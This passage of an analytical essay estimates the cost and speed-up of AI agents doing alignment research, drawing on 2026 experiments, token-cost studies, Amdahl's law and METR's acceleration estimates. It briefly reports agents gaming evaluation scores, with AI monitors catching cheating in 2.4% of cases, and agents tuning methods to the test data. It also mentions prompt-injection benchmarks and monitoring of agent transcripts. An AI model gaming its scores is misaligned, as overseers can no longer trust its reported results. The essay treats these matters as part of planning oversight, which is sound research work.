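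| Assumption about difficulty (researcher-years) | Chance from doubling the effort | Total effort for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, up to 10,000 | 30% | 3,160 |
| Log-uniform, up to 1 million | 10% | 31,600 |
| Log-uniform, up to 1 billion | 5% | 1 million |
| Pareto, *s* = 0.15 | 10% | 102,000 |
| Pareto, *s* = 0.5 | 29% | 4,000 |
| Bell curve centred on 10,000 | 10% | 15,900 |
| Bell curve centred on 100,000 | 2% | 107,000 |

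Three quite different distributions give 10%, so the shape of the curve matters less than how hard the planner thinks the problem is. Raising the upper limit from a million to a billion halves the chance that doubling the effort will solve the problem, but it multiplies the effort needed for an even chance of success by 32. The model is therefore much more useful for judging the next increase in effort than for setting a total budget.

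Cotton-Barratt finds it easier to name a plausible upper limit than a value for *s*, and suggests estimating *s* from a broad set of problems that people have solved. The set should also include unsolved problems, as Bergal's list of conjectures does. AI companies could test the log-uniform assumption on their own agents by giving them a fixed set of open problems and repeatedly doubling the time allowed. If the assumption holds, the agents should solve about the same number of additional problems with each doubling. Cotton-Barratt argues elsewhere that returns to research in whole fields are often roughly logarithmic, which offers some support for the assumption.

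The upper limit, *y*, should describe the problem, not the resources available. If researchers can supply at most 50,000 researcher-years before a deadline, setting *y* to 50,000 would assume that the work will succeed in time. With *y* at a million, the chance of success by the deadline is ln(50)/ln(1,000), or 57%.

The problem may also have no solution, as Großmann argues about alignment. A reader of the Global Priorities Project essay raised this, and Cotton-Barratt replied that planners can multiply the chance of success by their current probability that a solution exists. That probability should fall as work fails. Suppose it was 80% at the start of the example. An impossible problem would always have survived the first 1,000 researcher-years, while a solvable one had a 75% chance of surviving them. The updated probability that a solution exists is

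(0.8 × 0.75) / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2) = 75%

Doubling the effort then has a 7.5% chance of success instead of 10%. After 100,000 researcher-years without success, the probability that a solution exists would have fallen to 50%.

Treating the problem as a single threshold causes other difficulties. Some of the work may be predictable, such as 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing that a solution would still need. The planner should forecast that part separately and apply the model only to the rest. Researchers can also often see that they are nowhere near an answer, so they may have almost no chance of finding one in the next month, even if they have a reasonable chance within the next doubling of effort. Splitting the question into parts doesn't necessarily help, because one part may contain nearly all of the difficulty.

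The update also assumes that researchers would have recognised a solution if they had found one. This is a reasonable assumption for mathematical proofs. In conceptual alignment research, people might overlook a correct answer or accept a wrong one, in which case the 1,000 researcher-years without success would be weaker evidence of how hard the problem is.

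## What alignment research by AI agents has cost so far

Cost records are better for problems whose outcomes can be graded than for conceptual research. Anthropic gave cost figures for the AI agents in its two 2026 experiments, the source of the durations in the earlier task list.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April experiment studied weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model teach a strong one. Wen and colleagues used the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. A small model labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and a model eight times as large learned from those labels.

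The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would be right 80% of the time if it had learned from correct labels. A student that reaches 70% scores 0.5, and one that does no better than its teacher scores 0.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. They used 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of compute and model calls, or $22 per agent-hour. (Nine agents running without a break would have used 1,080 hours, so they weren't all active the whole time.)

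If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 researcher-hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in its August experiment, their labour would have cost $16,800, nearly as much as the agents. For similar money, the agents reached a score of 0.97 and the researchers 0.23, but nobody knows how many researcher-hours a score of 0.97 would have taken. The agents also started with the code for the human methods, so part of the cost of the researchers' seven days of work should be added to the agents' cost.

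The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents tune their methods to the test data.

Human guidance also affected how much progress the money bought. Each of the nine agents got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that a team without such directions quickly settled on similar ideas and scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the human score. Anthropic also chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, so similar progress on a typical alignment problem may cost more than $18,000.

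### From the test bed to a production model

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to new data, adjusting only their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, the latter still about twice the best human-tuned result. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. It relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

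The production trial on Claude Sonnet 4 described earlier, which showed no improvement beyond noise, may not have used the best method. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78 on the small models.

For a planner who wants a better production model, the $18,000 bought only a set of candidates. If the search costs *S*, each production trial costs *T*, and each candidate has an independent chance *p* of working, the expected cost of one working method is

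*S* + *T*/*p*

Suppose a trial costs $20,000 including staff time, and a quarter of candidates work. The planner would expect to run four trials and spend $98,000 in total, less than a fifth of it on the search. Both inputs are invented, because Wen and colleagues don't report what the Sonnet 4 trial cost. The formula also works only if the search supplies enough candidates and they don't all fail for the same reason.

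Searching directly on the target model avoids this step. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested over 50 solutions. The best one scored 65% on Petri, an automated audit in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Each attempt required training a far larger model than those in the April search, and the study doesn't report the cost.

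### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

Most of the August study used small models and the five-agent teams, 48-hour limit and half-hour training runs described earlier. A method's score was the geometric mean of the headroom closed on three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve just one of them. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

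For the human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures.

The agents needed an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. For a team of five, that is 32 agent-hours, or $128 at the study's figure of $4 per agent-hour. A human idea that took the full eight hours allowed cost $1,200, about nine times as much. The study does not treat this as a direct comparison, and the conditions differed: the humans submitted one written proposal without seeing any results, while the agents could test and revise theirs.

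On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents often had little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. If all 150 methods really closed 50% of the headroom, and measurement noise had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest score would be about 63% on average.

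At least some of the gains were real, though. On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

### Why $22 and $4 are different quantities

The $22 in the April experiment covers the agents' model calls and the chips that trained and ran the small models, while the $4 in the August study covers only model calls. The roughly fivefold drop over four months therefore doesn't measure how much cheaper agents became.

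The $4 per agent-hour leaves out the cost of chips, which can be roughly estimated from rental prices. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) assume that an Nvidia H100, a chip similar to the one in the August study, rents for $2.50–3 an hour. At that price, the 75 chip-hours of training for one failure cost about $190–225, which adds roughly $1 to each of the 240 agent-hours. Even if each agent had a chip reserved the whole time, the total would be at most $7 per agent-hour.

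Chips therefore explain only part of the difference. The April agents ran on an earlier model, and their training runs could take up to two hours, with no fixed limit per method. Wen and colleagues don't say how the $18,000 was divided, so it is unclear which of these factors mattered most.

Chips can also make up most of the cost. The August study ran two searches, each a week long, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 2 to 7 billion in the main experiments. Each of the 12 agents had eight H100s. At the same rental price, these chips add $20–24 per agent-hour, for a total of $24–28 if model calls still cost $4. A week with 12 agents then costs roughly $50,000, compared with about $8,000 for model calls alone. Planners should therefore forecast model calls and chips separately, since the cost of chips depends mainly on the size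 of the model under study.

### What both figures leave out

Neither figure includes the work of building the evaluations. The August researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark. With four to six benchmarks for each of the ten failures, they would have read 2,000–3,000 items. At two minutes each (an assumption), this would take 67–100 researcher-hours and cost $10,000–15,000 at the study's rate. Model calls for all ten searches cost at most $9,600. Reading examples may therefore have cost more than running the agents, even without counting rejected benchmarks.

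Saving money on evaluations can make the search worthless. One team in the August study worked on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads) with a single benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but only 2.0% and −11.9% on two others that the team hadn't used. How well a method transfers to other benchmarks depends partly on work that people do before the agents start.

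The figures also omit failed set-ups. Before settling on their final design, Wen and colleagues tried three ways for agents to share findings, as well as the fixed workflows and ready-made ideas mentioned earlier. The $18,000 covers one team of nine agents but none of this development. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of systems with several AI agents, is unusual in reporting a total that includes runs left out of the final paper. That total was $7,973.81, almost all for model calls and excluding salaries. An average run of one coding test, with 50 samples, cost $40.76, so the whole project cost about as much as 196 such runs.

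The third omission is human checking. The August agents wrote a short paper on each of their 1,601 methods so that people could inspect the work. Reading every paper at 15 minutes each would take 400 researcher-hours, or $60,000. Reading only the top three for each failure would take 7.5 hours. The researchers could narrow the list because they had scores, but fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise don't have such scores.

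Some checking is needed to catch attempts to game the score. In the August study, one AI monitor read the code of every method before training, and another scanned the agents' full working records afterwards. They caught cheating in 2.4% of cases. These monitors add to the cost of model calls, and it is unclear from the study whether the $4 includes them.

### Other projects that reported costs

Several other projects from 2026 published some of their costs. Rank and colleagues asked agents to train small language models to do well on particular tests, with ten hours and one H100 for each of 28 combinations of model and test. Model calls for the full set cost $600–750 with Claude Opus 4.6 and under $35 with several other models. H100 time for the full set cost up to $840 whichever agent model was used, so total costs differed by a factor of less than two even though the cost of model calls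 differed by a factor of about 20.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that worked on neural network designs for ten weeks. The agent used about 2,400 chip-hours, and a person spent one to two hours a day watching for breakdowns during active phases. At the prices above, the chip time would cost $6,000–7,200. Daily supervision for all ten weeks would take 70–140 researcher-hours and cost $10,500–21,000, which is probably the largest expense. The paper doesn't claim that the agent was cheaper than a human researcher.

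This project's cost per agent-hour also depends on whether the agent's inactive hours are counted. The agent was active for only about 10% of the ten weeks, and the rest went on training or waiting for chips. Counting only active hours reduces the total from 1,680 agent-hours to 168, which makes the cost per agent-hour ten times higher.

The agent can be the main expense when experiments are cheap. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), agents improved programs that play simulated games of cooperation. Twelve runs took 62.2 hours in total, of which the agents spent 25.6 reading results, planning and editing code. This work cost more than the experiments.

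| Project | Agent time | Model calls | Chips | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 800 hours | $18,000 including chips | Included | Not reported |
| August study, one failure | Up to 240 hours | Up to $960 | About 75 hours for training | Not reported |
| Rank and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | Up to 280 hours | $600–750 | Up to $840 | Not reported |
| Network design agent | Ten weeks, 10% active | Not logged | About 2,400 hours | 1–2 hours a day in active phases |
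| Cooperation games | 62.2 hours, 41% active | No total given | Not reported | Not reported |

The instructions agents receive also affect cost. In *ASI-Bench* (2026), agents without step-by-step guidance used 25–30% more text and took 18–22% longer than agents with complete guidance. But Wen and colleagues found that a prescribed workflow led to worse results, so guidance that lowers the cost may also make the research worse.

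### Predicting what a run will cost

Providers charge for model calls by the token, a word or fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems and counted the tokens. One run could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem. On average, a model's most expensive run on a problem cost about twice as much as its cheapest.

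One reason for the spread is that an agent re-reads its earlier work at every step. If it starts with *L* tokens and each step adds *g*, then *n* steps require it to read

*nL* + *g* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens. With *L* = 5,000 and *g* = 1,000, 20 steps take 290,000 tokens and 40 steps take 980,000. Doubling the number of steps more than triples the reading. Providers give a large discount for text the model has read before, but Bai and colleagues found that re-reading was still the largest cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

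Human estimates of a problem's difficulty only weakly predict how many tokens AI agents use on it. Experts estimated how long each problem would take a programmer, and the rank correlation between these estimates and token use was 0.32. On 6.7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than they did on the average problem rated at over an hour.

Failed attempts tend to use many tokens. Models used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved, probably because they failed to detect that they were stuck and kept trying. A planner who averages only the successful runs will therefore underestimate the tokens needed for research, where many attempts fail.

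Bai and colleagues also asked the models to inspect each problem and forecast their own token use. The correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and the forecasts were usually too low. Some models spent more than twice as much on the forecast as on the task. (The newer agents that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested more often overestimated their running time, but that was a different quantity on different tasks.)

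In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a program on past runs to forecast token use. Before the work started, its forecasts were only slightly more accurate than the agents' own. The table gives average errors in tokens for GPT-5.4 on software problems, where a typical run used about 250,000–310,000 tokens.

| Forecast | Total, before the run | Remainder, during the run |
|---|---|---|
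| Median of past runs | 179,000 | 130,000 |
| Agent's own forecast | 152,000 | 126,000 |
| TokenCast | 144,000 | 80,000 |

Before a run, the best of these forecasts was only 20% more accurate than predicting the same figure for every problem. TokenCast's advantage came from updating its forecast as the agent worked. It also judged uncertainty better. Before a run, the agents' 90% intervals contained the actual figure 52.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for TokenCast, whose intervals were about twice as wide.

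TokenCast needs records of similar work to forecast well. On a new kind of task, the forecasts it made during a run had errors 47% larger than those in the agents' own forecasts. After Ouyang and colleagues gave it data on 20 tasks of that kind, its errors were 15% smaller than the agents'. An alignment team could collect 20 such records within days, much faster than it could finish 20 whole projects.

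Variation in cost between independent runs partly cancels out in a large program. If the standard deviation of one run's cost equals its mean, the total cost of 400 such runs has a standard deviation of 5% of its mean. Changing the model, however, affects the cost of every run. On the same software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published findings, one agent scored 41.9 for $2.21 and another scored 46.7 for $12.67.

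Differences like these also make it harder to show that one research agent is better than another. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that a system that wins by spending far more on model calls doesn't necessarily have a better research method. It cites evidence that add-ons for web-browsing agents rarely beat a plain agent with the same token budget.

A planner can also limit the cost by fixing the running time, as the August researchers did, but the result is then uncertain. Their week-long search on the 72-billion-parameter model found its best method 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it. The search on the 32-billion-parameter model found its best method only 15 hours before the end. Stopping both searches after 88 hours would have saved almost half the cost but missed the best method for the smaller model.

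## Converting researcher-years into AI labour and compute

A planner can use a price per agent-hour only if they know how many agent-hours to buy. Analogies, formulas and task lists mostly predict human labour, because they are based on records of work done by people. If agents will do much of the research, the planner has to convert that prediction into agent-hours, compute and the remaining human labour.

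### From human hours to a mixed budget

Suppose one researcher would need 1,000 hours for a project. Agents can do 80% of the work, and an agent does that part 50 times faster. The agent's 800 hours of work shrink to 16, but the researcher still needs 200 hours for the rest. The total is 216 hours, so the project goes about 4.6 times faster. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

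speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that agents can do and *s* is their speed on it. With *p* at 80%, infinitely fast agents would raise the speed-up only to 5. Increasing *p* to 90% would raise it to about 8.5 with agents no faster than before.

Somebody also has to check what the agents produce. If each hour of replaced human work needs *c* hours of human checking, counting the results that people reject, the formula becomes

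speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s* + *pc*)

| Checking per replaced hour | Human hours | Agent's hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 16 | 4.6 |
| 6 minutes | 280 | 16 | 3.4 |
| 15 minutes | 400 | 16 | 2.4 |
| 30 minutes | 600 | 16 | 1.6 |

With 15 minutes of checking, the researcher spends as long reviewing the agent's work as doing the part the agent can't do. Experiments slow the project further. If 100 of the agent's 800 hours were spent waiting for training runs, which a faster agent can't shorten, the project would take 394 hours with six minutes of checking, a speed-up of 2.5.

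These formulas give elapsed time for work done in sequence. A budget needs separate lines for each resource:

human effort = *H* × (1 − *p* + *pc*)

agent-hours = *H* × *p* × *q*

experiment compute = number of experiments × chip-hours per experiment

*H* is the estimated effort for people working alone, and *q* is the number of agent-hours needed to replace one researcher-hour, including failed attempts. An agent that works 50 times faster than a person and never fails has a *q* of 0.02. Suppose a program would take people 100 researcher-years, or 200,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. If agents do 80% of the work (*p* = 0.8) and people spend six minutes checking each researcher-hour replaced, people would still contribute 28 researcher-years and the agents would need 3,200 hours. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the agents would need 32,000 hours. Those hours would cost about $700,000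 at $22 an hour, the rate from Anthropic's April experiment, while the human labour would cost $8.4 million at $150 an hour.

*q* could also be far higher. The August study loosely compares 32 agent-hours with up to eight researcher-hours, which suggests a *q* of about 4. At that value, the work would take 640,000 agent-hours and cost about $14 million. The estimate of agent labour therefore varies 200-fold, while the human part stays at 28 researcher-years.

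The number of experiments in a human plan is hard to carry over to AI labour, because people choose different experiments when implementation takes less work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes an Anthropic researcher whose colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI help, they try far more. A planner who keeps the experiment count from the human plan will therefore budget too little compute.

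### What share of the work agents do now

Anthropic published an estimate of a quantity similar to *p* in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the companies divide their compute. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

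The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. To measure this share, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes. Claude investigated how people and agents carried out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude rated the level of automation. By August, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

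If the 26% were a share of working time, removing it would speed up the whole by a factor of only 1/0.74 = 1.35. To double the pace, people would also have to finish the other 74% in about a third less time, so much of any large speed-up must come from work that people and agents do together. In the formula, *p* is a share of the work people would have done without AI. A sample of current tasks may overstate it, since agents make it easy to take on jobs that nobody would have done by hand. Another limitation is that the raters were the same kind of model as the workers.

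Choosing what to try next is one of the harder parts of research to hand over to AI. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

There is less evidence about *c*. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week and pass about 50 of them to human reviewers. That takes very little human time, but the monitors screen for dangerous actions, and deciding whether an experiment supports its conclusion is a different and slower task.

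### Trading labour against compute

Agents can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still needs chips. Whether more labour can make up for a shortage of chips depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces another. Economists often use this production function:

*R* = [*αL*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*C*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*R* is the total research input, *L* is labour and *C* is compute for experiments, each as a multiple of its starting amount. The weight *α* reflects how much labour matters, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − *ρ*). At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes *L*^*α* × *C*^(1−*α*), the Cobb-Douglas function. At 0.5, with compute fixed, it becomes Amdahl's law, with *α* in place of *p*. The table shows how much *R* grows as labour increases, with compute fixed and the two weighted equally.

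| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

The answers differ by a factor of about two for a modest increase in labour, once some substitution is possible, and by a factor of 15 for the increase that full automation might bring.

Most published calculations use an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025) call this an important assumption in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. Cotra (2026) also makes it, with equal weights, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ryan Greenblatt's model, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, doubling progress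 takes four times the labour with equal weights and 3.5 times with Greenblatt's. This difference in weights matters little compared with the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, no increase in labour alone would quite double progress.

No one has settled the number. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wide disagreement among experts about whether software improvements alone could drive runaway acceleration, partly because they disagree about how far research depends on compute. History is a poor guide because, if a company's staff and chips grow together, its records can't show what would have happened had only one of them grown. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that estimates of software progress depend on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of those assumptions could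 change some results by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the measured progress may also come from a few changes that help mainly in larger training runs, where extra researchers can't replace the chips.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labour has recently sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about two without compute becoming a bottleneck, which rules out the strictest bottleneck views, though bottlenecks may still appear later. This inference assumes that compute kept growing at its old rate while labour rose sharply. Tadepalli doubts that it did, because a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If labour and experiment compute both doubled, progress would double at any elasticity of substitution, so we could learn nothing from the speed-up about how well labour substitutes for compute.

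Alignment research may have a different elasticity and different weights from capabilities research, so an alignment team could learn more from a small experiment of its own. It could give the same agents the same failures to fix, first with a full allowance of chips and then with half. IT之家 reports that, according to Anthropic, safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. If the weight on labour were 0.8, ten times the labour would multiply progress by 6.3, compared with 3.5 at Greenblatt's 0.55.

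### Forethought's guess for full automation

Davidson and Houlden, writing for the research organisation Forethought, guess that once AI can replace every researcher at an AI company, software progress would be between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They define that point as having 30 equally capable AI systems for each person, each thinking 30 times as fast.

The range draws on surveys of AI researchers, a list of specific gains that such systems could bring, and a simple Cobb-Douglas calculation. All three involve a good deal of judgment, and Davidson and Houlden say that they don't have much confidence in the specific numbers. Still, their median discounts raw labour heavily. Thirty copies at 30 times human speed amount to 900 times the labour, but the median estimate is that progress would be about 8 times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.31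 (900^0.31 ≈ 8). Equal weights would give an exponent of 0.5 and make progress 30 times as fast, close to the top of their range.

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to growing compute, so if software progress became eight times faster while compute stayed constant, overall AI progress would be only about four times faster than before.

They also assume that nobody pauses to understand what the systems have found or to make sure development is safe. In the terms above, *p* is 1 and *c* is 0. Someone planning alignment research can't use a speed-up based on those assumptions, because checking whether the results are right is a large part of the job.

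### More copies or faster ones

Thirty copies of an agent and one agent working thirty times as fast count equally in a budget of agent-hours, but they affect a project differently. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers take up the time of those who already know the work, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team, from 45 pairs among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred.

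In a toy model of the effect, each member of a team loses 1% of the working day to every colleague. A team of 25 then gets as much done as 19 people working without interruption, a team of 50 as much as 25.5, and a team of 75 only as much as 19.5. Even the Lego teams in the opening section got only about 1.36 times faster when they doubled in size, which corresponds to *λ* = 0.44 in the research production function. With that value, ten times as many researchers would make only 2.8 times the progress.

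Cotra suggests picturing a tenfold gain in research labour as one researcher who experiences ten days for every calendar day, rather than as ten people in place of one. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have gained as much from hiring, no matter how many people it hired.

AI agents avoid some of the difficulties Brooks described. A new copy already has the others' skills and can read their notes, though it has to process all that text. But copies tend to approach problems in similar ways, as the agents in the April experiment did when nobody gave them different starting directions.

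In a 2023 essay, Nate Soares described nearly the opposite problem among people. He argued that skilled alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large doesn't finish in a quarter of the time, because each strong newcomer starts a new line of research and doesn't speed up anyone else's. If he is right, a hundred researchers working for a year can't replace a few working for decades, and a total in researcher-years is of little use without the number of people who will share the work.

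There are good replies to this, at least for some of the work. Pursuing independent directions can raise the chance of success even if they don't speed each other up. If each has a 5% chance of working, 20 of them have a 64% chance of producing at least one success, provided that people can recognise it. Many experiments also divide easily, as the ten separate failures in the August study did. And Soares was describing people who choose their own research agendas, whereas a company can assign any number of agents to one agenda. That helps only if the agenda is good and has parts that agents can work on separately. More agents might not help with a problem that one mind has to think through from beginning to end, though faster agents would.

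### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

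The benchmark part of the estimate uses a composite score from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Brinsa adds that the team wasn't unanimous, and that a relatively slow period before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is.

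Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The 80% figure is also disputed. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half after allowing for the extra experiment compute that faster researchers would have been given. The result depends partly on whether that compute is credited to AI, because on Tadepalli's account the company bought the chips in response to the AI uplift. A planner who assumes the same speed-up without the extra compute will expect too much progress.

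Cotra argues that doubling the pace of model progress would take much more than double the research labour. Model capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. With equal weights on labour and experiment compute, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Sustaining the pace takes even more labour because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's guess is that it would currently take about 10 times the labour.

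Kwa (2026) estimates the effect of coding agents from the amount of code merged. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the researchers' effective output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Kwa reasons that if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and the other work had taken half the time, no coding tool could have more than doubled the amount of useful code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and one reply suggests that teams may be testing more ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

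| Figure | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 12 times | Staff's sense of their own speed | Informal polls on Slack |
| 8 times | Code merged per day | Company records |
| About 10 times | Research labour | Cotra's calculation |
| About 2 times | Model improvement on well-defined tasks | METR's judgment |
| 26% | Share of research and development that Claude leads | Ratings by Claude |

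Only the last of these could include alignment work directly, and it is an average over everything Anthropic counts as AI research and development, so the share for alignment could be much higher or lower. METR's doubling concerns the capabilities of models, so dividing an alignment estimate by two because of METR's report applies a figure for capabilities research to alignment research. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

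### How badly people judge the speed-up

People's own estimates of how much faster AI makes them have a poor record, although asking researchers for them would be much simpler. Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR* summarises a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects. Predictions of the speed-up ranged from 24% to 40%, but the developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools. Afterwards they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. A manager who relied on their 20% estimate would have budgeted about 80 hours for a job that takes 100 hours without AI. With AI, the job would have taken 119 hours, nearly 50% over budget.

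Those were early-2025 tools, so the slowdown shouldn't be used in forecasts for 2027, but the gap between what developers believed and what was measured may last. METR tried to update the result, but the experiment had become hard to run. METR (2026) reports that many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. People who benefit most from AI are presumably the most likely to refuse, so their absence makes the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. It thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than before, but doesn't trust its data enough to give a figure.

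Surveys are easy to run, but their results depend a good deal on the question asked. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. One reason to expect such a gap is that people save the most time on tasks they wouldn't otherwise have considered worth doing. METR (2026) also reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

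The Slack polls at Anthropic may be less wishful than they look, even though a twelvefold gain in personal speed accompanied a twofold gain in model progress. With Greenblatt's weights, twelve times the labour and no extra compute would make software progress 3.9 times as fast, somewhat above the 2 to 3 times that Cotra infers. Staff who answered a loose question with an emoji may have overstated their gain by a factor of two or so, but not by six.

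Sceptics have made errors too. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Greenblatt, proposes a more careful question: how many hours' work would each employee have to do in an hour, without any AI, for the company to be as well off as it is now? Greenblatt thought an answer of four very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. So a planner can't get reliable estimates just by lowering every enthusiastic one. It would be better to time a random sample of tasks with and without agents, though this will work only while people are still willing to do the tasks without them.

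### Will capabilities research speed up first?

Many people in AI safety expect AI to accelerate capabilities research before it accelerates safety research, and Carlsmith's worry that humans will run out of time depends on this. The expectation follows from the conversion formula, because researchers can often judge capabilities work by whether a score rises, which makes *p* high and *c* low. Conceptual alignment work has no such score, and if agents can do only 20% of it, doing that part fifty times faster makes the whole only 1.24 times faster, even without counting the time spent on checking.

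The measurements so far are consistent with this expectation but don't confirm it. METR found its doubling on well-defined tasks and said the link to broader abilities was uncertain. Nobody has published a comparable figure for safety research.

One objection is that how much AI speeds up research depends on the kind of task rather than on whether the field is safety or capabilities. Agents have already beaten human ideas on alignment problems with gradable outcomes, and capabilities research has its own fuzzy tasks, such as deciding which large training run is worth the money. Compute may also favour safety. In the table below, Greenblatt's 0.55 and the 1.24 just calculated come from earlier in this section, and the other inputs are invented. The last column is the labour speed-up raised to the power of its weight.

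| Work | Labour speed-up | Weight on labour | Faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
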